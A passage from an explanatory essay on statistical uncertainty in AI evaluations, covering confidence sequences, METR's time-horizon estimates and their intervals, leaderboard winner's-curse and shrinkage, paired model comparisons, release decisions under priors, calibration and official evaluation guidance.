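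If the true rate is 40%, the gambler neither gains nor loses on average. A theorem by the mathematician Jean Ville implies that the chance of the capital ever reaching 20 units is then at most 1 in 20. The interval therefore excludes every candidate rate against which the gambler has at least 20 units. After 1 success in 20 attempts, the capital is 98 units against a rate of 40% and 0.83 against a rate of 20%, so the interval excludes 40% but includes 20%. The full interval is 0.01% to 34.2%, about nine percentage points wider than the Clopper-Pearson interval of 0.1% to 24.9%, because it allows stopping at any time.

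The method still assumes that each attempt has the same expected success rate, whatever happened before. A red team that learns from its failures violates this assumption, because its later attempts succeed more often than its early ones. A confidence sequence allows this team to stop whenever it likes, but it covers only this team's true success rate, so it doesn't account for differences between teams.

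*CELEUS* (2026) introduces a method for large benchmarks that also builds its intervals by betting but needs fewer scored answers. It draws questions from a fixed pool, favouring those likely to be informative, and uses a smaller model to provide provisional scores for the rest. In tests on three benchmarks, it needed between 3,156 and 5,840 scored answers to reach an interval 5 percentage points wide, 54% to 62% fewer than a standard betting method with random sampling. In a separate simulation with a 5% error limit, its intervals missed the true value 2.1% of the time at the moment of stopping, compared with 16.1% for Cer-Eval, an earlier method that also stops when its interval is narrow enough.

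The savings are measured against another method that allows stopping at any time. A test with a fixed number of independent questions needs at most about 1,540 answers for a 95% interval of the same width. CELEUS also relies on a large pool of questions drawn at random from the population of interest. A red-team campaign has no such pool, and 200 attempts would be far too few.

Pilditch's tool is Bayesian and stops running trials when a credible interval is narrow enough. In nine validation runs, it would have saved between 57% and 97% of the planned trials and changed the scores very little. But narrow intervals need not have the stated coverage. In one simulation, the 94% intervals from the tool's model for right-or-wrong data contained the true value only about 80% of the time. Pilditch attributes this to the limited amount of data and says the tool guarantees the width of its intervals,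 not their coverage.

### Bets on attempts and bets on the interval

Each gambler in these constructions bets on the next attempt, and the bet ends as soon as someone scores the reply. The buyer of a ticket instead bets that the finished interval contains the true rate, which no single attempt reveals.

*Improving Data Analysis by Testing by Betting* (Shafer, 2023) bases a theory of statistical evidence on the first kind of bet. A probability forecast loses credibility to the extent that someone betting against it multiplies their initial stake without ever risking more than that stake. The team can decide after each result whether to continue and what to try next, even if it never had a plan. Shafer calls this optional continuation, to distinguish it from optional stopping, in which the stopping rule exists from the start. *E-values as statistical evidence* (2026) places measures of this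 kind between the two camps in the dispute over the likelihood principle, because they are closely related to likelihood ratios but using them does not require defining evidence as a likelihood ratio.

Capital of 98 against a rate of 40% is strong evidence against that rate, but the odds against 40% aren't necessarily 98 to 1, because they also depend on how plausible 40% was before the campaign. The probability that the interval contains the true rate depends on prior beliefs too. After 1 success in 20 attempts, someone with a uniform prior would assign a probability of 0.998 to the range from 0.01% to 34.2%. The developer from the earlier example, who was convinced that the model fails about once in 10,000 trials, would assign it only 0.66.

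## How should wide intervals on benchmark results be read?

The interval around a benchmark result usually measures only the error due to which tasks happened to be included in the benchmark. Someone betting on whether the interval contains the true value has to account for other errors too, and can use knowledge from outside the benchmark, so the right probability to bet on can be higher or lower than the interval's stated confidence level. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, publishes results with very wide intervals and has said publicly where it disagrees with them.

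### How METR estimates a time horizon

A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task that it completes in half of its attempts. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines length as the time a human expert needs, not how long the model works. The suite METR used for most of 2026 has 228 software tasks, from a few seconds to more than 20 hours long. METR timed paid professionals on most of them and used estimates for the rest. Each model attempts each task about six to eight times.

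METR then fits a logistic curve to the model's successes and failures:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β),

where t is the task's human time, h is the model's time horizon and β controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the probability is one half. METR chooses the h and β that make the observed results most probable, and gives less weight to each task in a large family of similar tasks.

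METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, has a 50% horizon of 289 minutes and an 80% horizon of only 27 minutes. Those two points imply a very flat curve, with a β of about 0.58. On that curve, the chance of success is 96% on a one-minute task, 43% on an eight-hour task and 28% on a 24-hour task. When the curve is this flat, a small error in the success rate causes a large error in the horizon. If success rates near the 50% point were 5 percentage points higher, the 50% horizon would be about 40% longer.

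METR computes the interval with a three-stage bootstrap. Each resample draws task families at random, then tasks from each family, then attempts from each task. METR refits the curve to every resample, and the middle 95% of the resulting horizons form the interval.

Resampling only the attempts would make the interval far too narrow, because attempts at the same task tend to have the same result. For example, on tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) calculated in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that about 60% of the sets of repeated attempts would be all successes or all failures if attempts were independent, but the actual figure was 83%.

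### What the interval leaves out

Thomas Kwa, a main author of METR's original 2025 paper on time horizons, explains in METR's *Clarifying limitations of time horizon* (2026) that the error bars describe how the estimate would vary if METR had drawn different tasks. In METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), Alexander Barry estimated the size of several other errors. The table combines their figures for the 50% horizon.

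| Source of error | In the interval? | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|
| Which tasks the suite contains, and luck in the attempts | Yes | Often a factor of 2 in each direction |
| Shape of the success curve | No | Up to 35% lower for recent models |
| Random errors in the human times | No | Perhaps 30% lower for the strongest models, but anything from 0% to 60% is possible |
| Conventions for measuring human times | No | More than a factor of 1.25 |
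| Whether the tasks represent other work | No | 40 to 100 times lower for visual computer tasks |

The second and third errors mostly push recent estimates up, so a bettor should move the centre of the interval down as well as widen it.

The last row is the hardest to turn into a probability. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolated METR horizons with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI in their own work. At 80% success, the extrapolations are 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. Naam derived the extrapolations from a separate index of AI capabilities, so they aren't METR measurements. But even a much smaller gap would matter to someone betting on what a model can do in an office, and the bootstrap can't detect it.

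### METR's doubts about its own upper limit

METR's December 2025 announcement, quoted in *Claude Opus 4.5 achieves 50%-time horizon of around 4 hrs 49 mins*, gave a 95% interval of 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes for Opus 4.5's time horizon. METR did not think the upper end reflected the model's actual capabilities, because the suite had too few long tasks to rule out a high value. METR said it "would be surprised" if further investigation showed a horizon of more than 20 hours.

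METR could be surprised by a value above 20 hours without disagreeing with the interval. Someone who read the interval as a bet, with 2.5% of the probability beyond each end, would be surprised too. METR departed from the interval by discounting its upper end for reasons the bootstrap does not use: its staff's experience with the model and the model's performance on tasks outside the suite and on other benchmarks. METR did not state a probability, so nobody can tell how far below 2.5% it was.

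In January 2026, METR re-estimated the horizon with a larger suite that had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, up from 14. *Time Horizon 1.1* puts Opus 4.5 at 320 minutes, with an interval of 170 to 729 minutes (about 3 to 12 hours). The upper end fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times, and 20 hours is now well outside the interval.

This supports METR's judgement but is not conclusive, because the new figure is also an estimate and METR had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 long tasks. In March 2026, METR also corrected a mistake in its curve fitting, and the correction lowered its estimates of recent models' horizons by up to 20%.

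### Did the old intervals contain the new estimates?

METR's re-estimate is a small check on the older intervals. Its table gives both an old and a new estimate for seven models, shown here in minutes.

| Model | Old estimate and 95% interval | New estimate | Inside the old interval? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 (110 to 1,268) | 320 | Yes |
| GPT-5 | 138 (68 to 281) | 214 | Yes |
| o3 | 94 (48 to 165) | 121 | Yes |
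| Claude Opus 4 | 86 (44 to 144) | 101 | Yes |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 56 (28 to 94) | 60 | Yes |
| GPT-4 1106 | 8.5 (4.0 to 16.1) | 3.6 | No |
| GPT-4 0314 | 5.4 (2.5 to 10.3) | 3.5 | Yes |

Seven cases are a weak test of coverage, although six out of seven looks close to 95%. Even if the cases were independent, the Clopper-Pearson interval for the coverage would run from 42% to 99.6%. They are not independent, because all seven models attempted the same tasks.

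The overlap between the two suites is a bigger problem. METR kept 155 of its 170 old tasks, though it revised some of them, and added 73. An unlucky draw of tasks in the old suite therefore affects the new estimate too. A rough calculation shows the size of the effect if each estimate is treated as a plain average over unrelated tasks from one large pool. With 155 shared tasks, the new estimate would fall inside the old 95% interval more than 99% of the time. With 228 entirely new tasks, that would drop to 86%, because the new estimate would have its own independent error. Both figures differ from the interval's coverage, which is how often intervals built this way contain the true value.

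Even one miss in seven is unexpected by this rough calculation. The most likely explanation is that the two suites measure slightly different things. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a different distribution of difficulty. Estimates fell for the older models and rose for the newer ones.

### How much the analysis matters

Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, came so close to the limits of METR's task suite that its estimated time horizon depends heavily on the method. METR put the horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). None of the tasks is longer than 30 hours, so the upper part of that interval comes from extending the curve past the longest task. METR now warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with this suite.

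Better results can lower a model's estimated horizon. When Barry changed the data so that Opus 4.6 succeeded at every task shorter than 15 minutes, its estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. In the original data, the model sometimes fails very easy tasks. The logistic curve can fit those failures only by becoming flatter, and a flatter curve reaches 50% later.

A few tasks can matter just as much. Leaving out METR's public tasks cuts the Opus 4.6 estimate from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes, mostly because the model did well on a few public tasks about optimising code. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them.

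Human times are also noisy. Barry estimates that 80% of individual timings are within a factor of about 3 of the task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates within a factor of 4. The longest recorded times are probably overestimates, since a task is more likely to rank near the top if its error was upward. Adjusting for this noise reduces the Opus 4.6 estimate to 7 hours 38 minutes, though Barry warns against relying on the exact figure.

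Barry concludes that reasonable choices generally stay within METR's intervals. That holds when these changes are made separately, but applying both the noise adjustment and the restriction to private tasks gives estimates between 5 hours 9 minutes and 5 hours 36 minutes, depending on the curve. The lowest is just below the interval, which runs from 5.3 hours (5 hours 18 minutes) to 66 hours.

Nguyen and Fithian's reanalysis of October 2026 allows the relationship between human time and difficulty to bend. They found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are about equally hard for AI models, so going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The new curve substantially changed the estimates for six models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes and moved some of them outside METR's 95% intervals. For the strongest models,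 the two methods give nearly the same estimates. The wrong curve shape therefore caused the largest errors for older models, for which METR had plenty of tasks around the estimated horizon.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 29 November 2026) included the uncertainty in human times and found that intervals widened by only 14%. A systematic error would matter more. If all the human times were wrong in the same direction, by as much as individual people typically differ, horizons would change by a factor of 2.3. Counting failed human attempts, which METR ignores, raises horizons by 28% to 47%.

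The doubling time, or how long the best models take to double their horizon, changed by less than 10% in every version of ErnestScribbler's analysis. Multiplying every horizon by the same factor shifts the whole trend but leaves the doubling time the same. A bet on the rate of progress is therefore safer than a bet on one model's horizon. This would not hold if the error grew with task length, for instance because METR had given harder tasks to stronger professionals. ErnestScribbler could not test for this without more data from METR.

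Horizons at 80% success are more disputed. Moss (2026), in *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, argues that METR overstates them by roughly a factor of ten because it ignores how much tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. Barry's alternative curves raise them for recent models by up to 100%. Because experts disagree even about the direction of the error, METR's interval for an 80% horizon is a poor basis for betting odds.

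### A forecast beside an interval

On 14 January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, published a forecast of the longest 50% horizon at the end of the year. Her median was 24 hours, her 20th percentile about 15 hours and her 80th percentile about 40 hours. These percentiles express her own probabilities and involve no repeated sampling, so they can be converted directly into betting prices. She gave 15 to 40 hours a 60% probability, so she would have paid 0.60 for a ticket that pays 1 if the horizon falls in that range.

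If the forecaster's uncertainty followed a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, her 95% range would have been roughly 8 to 77 hours. METR's interval for Opus 4.6 is 5.3 to 66 hours, which is slightly wider in relative terms. Her trend-line forecast of the best horizon eleven months ahead was therefore about as uncertain as METR's measurement of an existing model's horizon.

In March, Cotra decided that the forecast had been much too low and guessed more than 100 hours instead. She had given this less than a 1% chance in January, under the same bell curve. Her evidence was that Opus 4.6 had solved 14 of the suite's 19 longest tasks at least some of the time, and that AI agents had built a web browser and a C compiler. She did not take the 12-hour estimate literally and used outside knowledge to bet on higher values, whereas METR had used it to discount the upper end for Opus 4.5.

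By the summer, the suite could no longer produce even a wide interval for the best models. In June, METR ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not set an upper bound on the model's capabilities. METR instead used the trend and information from Anthropic to judge that the model probably could not automate research projects lasting several weeks.

METR introduced a new task suite in November 2026. It adds tasks far longer than the old ones and more open-ended work, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) concludes that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. Cotra's forecast was about the old kind of task, so a horizon from the new suite can't settle it. Models remained weaker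 at work that needs judgement than at coding. When METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the results useful.

### The top score is usually too high

Readers of a benchmark table tend to look first at the top-ranked model, whose score is more likely than the others to have been raised by luck.

Suppose ten models all have a true accuracy of 70%, and each answers 50 questions, with independent errors. Each model's score has a standard deviation of 6.5 percentage points, so the ten scores will differ by chance. On average, the highest of the ten will be about 80%.

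If ten models each have a true accuracy of 70%, the 95% Wilson interval misses it about 4% of the time for a model chosen before the test, but 17% of the time for whichever model comes first. The interval lies entirely above 70% if a model answers at least 42 questions correctly. Each model has only a 1.8% chance of doing so, but the chance that at least one of the ten does is 1 − 0.982^10, or about 17%. The Clopper-Pearson interval misses equally often. Someone who pays 0.95 for a ticket worth 1 if the winner's interval contains the true accuracy therefore loses about 0.12 on average. With 100 such models, the winner's interval would miss 84% of the time.

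The winner's interval falls furthest short of its usual coverage when the models are nearly equal. If one model is far better than the rest, it will come first almost regardless of luck, and its interval will have close to the usual coverage.

### Shrinkage

Shrinkage corrects for this by moving each score towards the average of the group. It works like the hierarchical prior built from earlier models, except that the prior comes from the other entries on the leaderboard. The table shows the effect of shrinkage on a model that scores 80% on 50 questions when the group averages 70%.

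| Standard deviation of true accuracies | Weight on the model's own score | Shrunken estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 0% | 70.0% |
| 5 points | 38% | 73.8% |
| 10 points | 71% | 77.1% |
| 20 points | 92% | 79.2% |

An evaluator can estimate the true spread among models by subtracting the variance due to chance from the variance of their scores. With 50 questions, chance alone produces a variance of about 42 squared points. If the scores have a standard deviation of 8.2 points, their variance is 67, which leaves 25 for real differences, or a standard deviation of 5 points. With only ten models, this estimate is rough.

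If the models' true scores have a spread of 5 points, the winner's 95% credible interval is about 66% to 81%, compared with a Wilson interval of 67% to 89%. If the prior is right, 95% is the right probability to bet on for this credible interval even though the model came first, because the other models' scores add no information about it once the bettor knows the group's average and spread. But the estimate is too low for a model that really is exceptional, just as it was for an unusually unsafe model under a prior from safer ones.

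The same method works on a time horizon. When METR released its larger suite, it estimated that horizons had doubled every 131 days since 2023. At that rate, the best horizon would have grown from 5 hours with Opus 4.5 to about 7.5 hours when Opus 4.6 came out. A bettor might centre a prior there, with a 95% range of half to twice that value. If METR's interval is treated as a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, this prior shrinks the estimate of 12 hours to about 8.4 hours, with a 95% range of roughly 4.6 to 15. A bettor who thinks progress has sped up would use a higher centre or a wider prior and shrink the estimate less.

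### Comparing models on the same tasks

Two models' scores can differ significantly even if their intervals overlap. People often treat such models as tied, which is too strict even when the models answer different questions. Suppose each score has a 95% interval of plus or minus 10 points. The intervals overlap until the scores are 20 points apart, but the 95% interval for the difference between two independent scores is about plus or minus 14 points, because the errors partly cancel.

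When both models answer the same questions, how often they succeed and fail together matters more than their separate intervals, which don't include that information. Suppose model A answers 41 of 50 questions correctly and model B answers 35. Their Wilson intervals are 69% to 90% and 56% to 81%, which overlap considerably. Either of the following patterns could produce these scores.

| | Questions only A gets right | Questions only B gets right | Chance of a split at least this uneven if A and B are equally good | Price of a ticket on "A is better" |
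|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern 1 | 6 | 0 | 3% | 0.99 |
| Pattern 2 | 12 | 6 | 24% | 0.92 |

Questions that both models get right or both get wrong don't show which model is better. If the models were equally good, each question on which they differ would be like a coin toss, and six heads in six tosses are less likely than 12 heads in 18. If an evaluator publishes only the two scores and their intervals, readers can't tell these two patterns apart. The betting probabilities use a uniform prior for the share of the differing questions that A gets right.

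When METR moved to new testing software, it ran five models on the same tasks in both the old and the new software. The horizon for o3 was 94 minutes in the old software (49 to 171) and 78 minutes in the new (39 to 150), so the intervals overlap almost completely. Yet in a paired test, which compares the scores task by task, o3 and GPT-4o both did significantly better in the old software. The two intervals are wide mainly because a different set of tasks might have given a different horizon, but that uncertainty affects both runs in much the same way.

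Kwa notes that error bars for comparisons between AI models are "a bit smaller" than those for a single model's horizon because the models' results are correlated. Barry (2026) explains in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* that Epoch AI, a research organisation that combines many benchmarks into one capability index, has switched to a Bayesian model partly to compare AI models directly. A reliable difference can still be too small to matter. Kwa thinks it makes little sense to care whether a new model's horizon is 10% or 20% above the previous best.

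## How should an evaluator report the interval and the bet?

An evaluator should report both the confidence interval and a betting probability, with enough detail for readers to replace the prior with their own. A regulator that judges many tests from companies it doesn't trust has good reason to rely on the interval's guaranteed coverage, while someone deciding whether to release one model needs a probability.

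### What coverage does for a regulator

Suppose a regulator approves a model only if the one-sided 95% upper bound on its failure rate is below 10%. The smallest test a model can pass is 29 trials with no failures, which gives a bound of 9.8%. A model that fails exactly 10% of the time has a 4.7% chance of passing this test, and a worse model has a smaller chance. The regulator can therefore promise that any model with a failure rate of 10% or more has at most a 5% chance of approval, whatever its developer believes about it.

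The guarantee depends on the regulator seeing every test. A developer who privately runs the 29 trials ten times and submits the best result has a 38% chance of getting a model with a 10% failure rate approved. Registering each test before it starts would prevent this. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from an international network of public AI institutes, describes preregistration as best practice.

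### One deployment decision

According to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), France's AI evaluation institute, INESIA, advises evaluators to settle first which decision a test will inform, for whom, and which results would change it. Suppose a company must choose between releasing a model now and delaying it for more safety work. It considers a failure rate above 10% unsafe. Releasing an unsafe model would cost 20 million, and a delay would cost 1 million whether or not the model is safe.

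If p is the probability that the failure rate is above 10%, releasing costs 20p million on average. The two options cost the same when

p = cost of delay / cost of an unsafe release = 1/20 = 5%.

The company should release the model if p is below 5% and delay it otherwise.

The test had 1 failure in 20 trials. With the prior from eight earlier models, Beta(2.2, 52.8), the posterior probability of a failure rate above 10% is 2.3%. Releasing then costs a little under half a million on average, so the company should release. With a uniform prior, the probability is 36% and releasing costs about 7 million on average, so the company should delay.

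If the company is unsure whether the new model resembles the old ones, it can put some weight on the uniform prior and the rest on the prior from earlier models. One failure in 20 trials has a probability of 30% under the earlier models' prior and 5% under the uniform prior, so the result is evidence that the new model resembles the old ones. The posterior probability of an unsafe rate is below 5% as long as the uniform prior starts with less than about 36% of the weight.

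A rule based only on the upper bound would delay the release, because the one-sided bound after 1 failure in 20 trials is 21.6%. Any result from 20 trials would have led to a delay, since even 20 trials without a failure give a bound of 13.9%. With 1 failure, the bound drops below 10% only at 46 trials. Under the company's posterior, the chance that the 26 further trials have no failures is 38%, so a model that is almost 98% likely to be safe would probably not pass after 46 trials.

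The upper bound also doesn't depend on the costs. If an unsafe release cost 100 million instead of 20 million, the break-even probability would be 1%, and a company that put the probability at 2.3% should delay.

A single threshold describes harm crudely, because a failure rate of 11% counts the same as one of 60%. If harm grows in proportion to the failure rate, the company needs the posterior average of that rate, which is 4.3% here, instead of the probability that it exceeds 10%.

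### A report on 1 failure in 20 trials

The report for this test could fit in a short table.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Result | 1 failure in 20 trials; the evaluator fixed the number of trials in advance |
| Repetition | 20 new prompts from the same pool, one run each, with the same model version, settings and judge |
| Interval | 95% Clopper-Pearson interval of 0.1% to 24.9% |
| Actual coverage | At least 95.8% at every failure rate, if the trials are independent |
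| Prior | Beta(2.2, 52.8), fitted to eight earlier models; the evaluator's statistician filed it before the first trial |
| Price | 0.98 for a ticket on a failure rate below 10% |
| Price under other priors | 0.89 if the earlier records get a tenth of their weight, 0.76 with the Jeffreys prior, 0.64 with the uniform prior |

Readers can redo every calculation from the raw counts. They can see from the entry on repetition that the interval does not cover other teams' prompts or a later version of the model.

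The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026) shows why that entry is necessary. It distinguishes a model's accuracy on a benchmark's own questions from its accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. The usual formula divides the standard deviation of the question scores by the square root of the number of questions. The resulting intervals are valid for the wider population but needlessly wide for the fixed benchmark. On a set of difficult science questions, some pairs of models may differ significantly on the benchmark but not on the wider population. A reader who sees only "95% interval" can't tell which of the two accuracies it describes.

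The bet is that the failure rate is below 10%, not that it falls within the interval, because the company's decision depends on that threshold. The decision also depends on the prior. If the earlier records get only a tenth of their weight, the probability of an unsafe rate is 11%, and the company should delay.

Evaluators should label an interval so that readers know whether it depends on a prior. Arawjo calls all the intervals in the evalstats package confidence intervals for simplicity, while acknowledging that the Bayesian ones are technically credible intervals. This does little harm with a uniform prior. But the eight-model prior gives a credible interval of 1.0% to 9.8%, and a regulator who mistook this for a confidence interval would think that the 20 trials alone had ruled out a rate of 15%.

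UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* reports that the network of AI institutes also agreed that non-specialists should be able to understand an evaluation's headline findings. For this test, a headline could be: "One of 20 attempts failed. Given this result and the records of eight earlier models, we estimate about a 2% chance that the failure rate is above 10%. Without those records, we would estimate about 36%."

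### Checking a stated probability

More trials can settle a ticket on one model. If 200 further trials produce 8 failures, the upper limit of their Clopper-Pearson interval is 7.7%, and buyer and seller can reasonably agree that the failure rate is below 10%. If the true rate is 9%, it would take about 3,000 trials to show that it is below 10%. The further trials must use the same model version and pool of prompts, or they will measure a different failure rate.

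The outcome of one bet is a poor test of an evaluator's judgement, because someone who gives a statement a probability of 0.98 and someone who gives it 0.70 both expect it to be true. A better test is whether the evaluator is calibrated, meaning that statements given a probability of 0.95 come true 95% of the time, those given 0.70 come true 70% of the time, and so on. METR doubted its own upper limit for Claude Opus 4.5 but gave no probability, so that doubt can't be used to check its calibration.

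A record of past statements is a small sample too. Suppose an evaluator gave 20 statements a probability of 0.95 each, and 3 turned out to be false. Even a perfectly calibrated evaluator would have at least that many false statements 7.5% of the time. If 30 of 200 independent statements were false, the evaluator would almost certainly be overconfident. Statements about similar models tend to be wrong together, so they provide less evidence about calibration than the same number of independent statements.

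The outcomes used to settle the bets also need to be recorded correctly. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) describes a customer-service benchmark for AI agents that had some wrong answer keys, so agents that had confidently and correctly solved a task appeared overconfident. When the researchers kept only verified tasks, almost every agent's scores for predicting its own success improved. Bets at high probabilities are especially sensitive to such errors. If bets at a probability of 0.98 do win 98% of the time, recording 2% of the outcomes wrongly doubles the apparent share of losing bets from 2% to about 4%.

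An evaluator can also be calibrated without being informative, for example by ignoring the data and reporting the whole range of values 95% of the time.

The interval score, which Robert Winkler proposed in 1972, rewards both accuracy and narrow ranges. For an interval from L to U with a stated level of 1 − α, the score is

S = (U − L) + (2/α) · d,

where d is the distance from the true value to the nearer end of the interval, or 0 if the true value is inside. Lower scores are better. At a 95% level, α is 0.05, so each percentage point by which the interval misses adds 40 points. The table shows approximate scores for three intervals after 1 failure in 20 trials.

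| Interval | Score if the true rate is 4% | Score if the true rate is 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Clopper-Pearson, 0.1% to 24.9% | 25 | 25 |
| Prior from eight earlier models, 1.0% to 9.8% | 9 | 420 |
| Developer's prior of about 1 failure in 10,000, 0.002% to 0.06% | 160 | 800 |

If these were the only two possible rates, the interval from the eight-model prior would score better on average than the Clopper-Pearson interval as long as the chance of a 20% rate was below about 4%.

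The score encourages honesty because an evaluator can't expect to improve it by exaggerating or hiding doubt. Raising the upper end by one point always adds 1 to the width, but takes 40 off the penalty if the true value is at least one point above the original end. So raising the upper end improves the expected score until only 1/40, or 2.5%, of the evaluator's probability lies above it. The same reasoning applies to lowering the lower end, so the interval with the best expected score leaves out 2.5% of the evaluator's probability on each side.

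### Overconfidence in people and language models

The eight-model prior comes from records. An evaluator without records has to rely on judgement, and people often give ranges that are far too narrow. In *A Progress Report on the Training of Probability Assessors* (1982), Marc Alpert and Howard Raiffa asked business students for ranges they were 98% sure contained various factual quantities. About 43% of the true values fell outside the ranges, instead of 2%. In groups that received feedback after a first round, about a fifth still fell outside in the second. Max Henrion and Baruch Fischhoff reported in 1986 that even expert physicists had often published error ranges that were too narrow for constants such as the speed of light.

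Language models have shown a similar weakness. *LLMs are Overconfident* (Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues, 2025) introduced FermiEval, a set of estimation questions from science competitions, such as how many pennies it would take to cover Pennsylvania. The answers are powers of ten. On average, the models' 99% intervals contained the right answer only about 65% of the time.

Asking GPT-4o mini for a higher confidence level made little difference to how often its intervals contained the answer, which was 63% of the time at a requested level of 90%, 59% at 95% and 64% at 99%. Epstein and colleagues suggest that a model uses only part of the distribution it has inferred and leaves out the tails. This would explain why coverage does not rise with the requested level, but they present it as an assumption and do not test it directly.

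They also corrected the intervals with conformal prediction, which uses past errors to decide how much to widen new intervals. For each of n earlier questions, they measured how far the answer lay outside the model's interval, counting the distance as negative if it was inside. They then sorted these distances from smallest to largest and moved both ends of every new interval outwards by the distance at position (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up. At the 99% level, this brought coverage close to 99% and reduced the average interval score for three models from about 293 to 119, even though the intervals were wider.

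An evaluator could correct personal estimates in the same way, but a 95% interval requires at least 19 past cases. With fewer, such as eight earlier models, the required position is past the end of the sorted list. The guarantee is also an average over new cases that resemble the old ones, and an unusual model may not resemble them.

FermiEval tested small models that are now old. The Princeton researchers tested 14 stronger models, released between early 2024 and late 2025, in more than 500 benchmark runs. Most agents could not distinguish the tasks they would complete from those they would fail, and reliability, which includes this ability, had improved much less than accuracy. The two results are not directly comparable, because predicting success on a task is a different skill from giving a numerical range. Both are reasons to check a model's record before using the model to supply a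 prior.

An evaluator's track record can also change the decision. If the evaluator's past statements at 0.98 came true only 85% of the time, the company should start from 0.85. That leaves a 15% chance that the new model is unsafe, three times the break-even probability.

### What official guidance asks for

Official guidance on AI evaluation calls for uncertainty estimates but contains little about the difference between coverage and a betting probability. In January 2026, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced AI 800-2, a draft of voluntary practices. Arawjo notes that proposals from NIST and the Canadian AI Safety Institute call for confidence intervals, but that such calls often leave practitioners to choose the method, with no recommendations for small samples.

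According to the Princeton comment, the draft attributes variation in results to the randomness of a model's replies and to the hypothetical sampling of test questions, and it advises evaluators to qualify their claims. It also draws on Possolo's (2015) *Simple Guide for Evaluating and Expressing the Uncertainty of NIST Measurement Results*, a general guide to measurement that clearly favours the betting interpretation. Possolo uses probability distributions to describe states of knowledge about a true value, and defines a coverage region as a set of values that, with a specified probability, "is believed to include the true value". He recommends Bayesian methods when there is relevant information from before or outside the experiment, which would include the records of eight earlier models.

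ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, written by the Canadian AI Safety Institute, proposes confidence intervals for almost all evaluations. It gives a third interpretation, describing an interval as the range of scores to expect if the evaluator repeated the test with different but similar questions. In its example, a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly has a 95% interval of 74% to 89%.

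But the second test has its own sampling error, so its score would fall inside the first test's interval only about 83% of the time. A range with a 95% chance of containing the second score would run from about 73% to 93%. ISED adds that if another model scored 87, the overlapping intervals might mean there was statistically no reason to believe that model was better. If the two models answered separate sets of questions, a bettor with uniform priors would still put the probability that the other model is better at about 0.78.

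The July 2026 guidance from the international network NAAIMES lists standard errors, confidence intervals and credible intervals as alternative ways to report uncertainty. It does not explain how their meanings differ, and it leaves the interpretation of results outside its scope. It also excludes red-team tests and evaluations of how likely a model is to behave in a certain way, so it does not cover a test like the one with 1 failure in 20 trials.

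The EU's code for developers of general-purpose AI comes closer to requiring a bet. Companies that sign it commit to estimating the likelihood and severity of each systemic risk, according to an encyclopedia article, *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. A confidence interval for a failure rate can inform that estimate, but turning it into a likelihood requires a prior and a judgement of how often people will use the model in ways that could trigger the failure.
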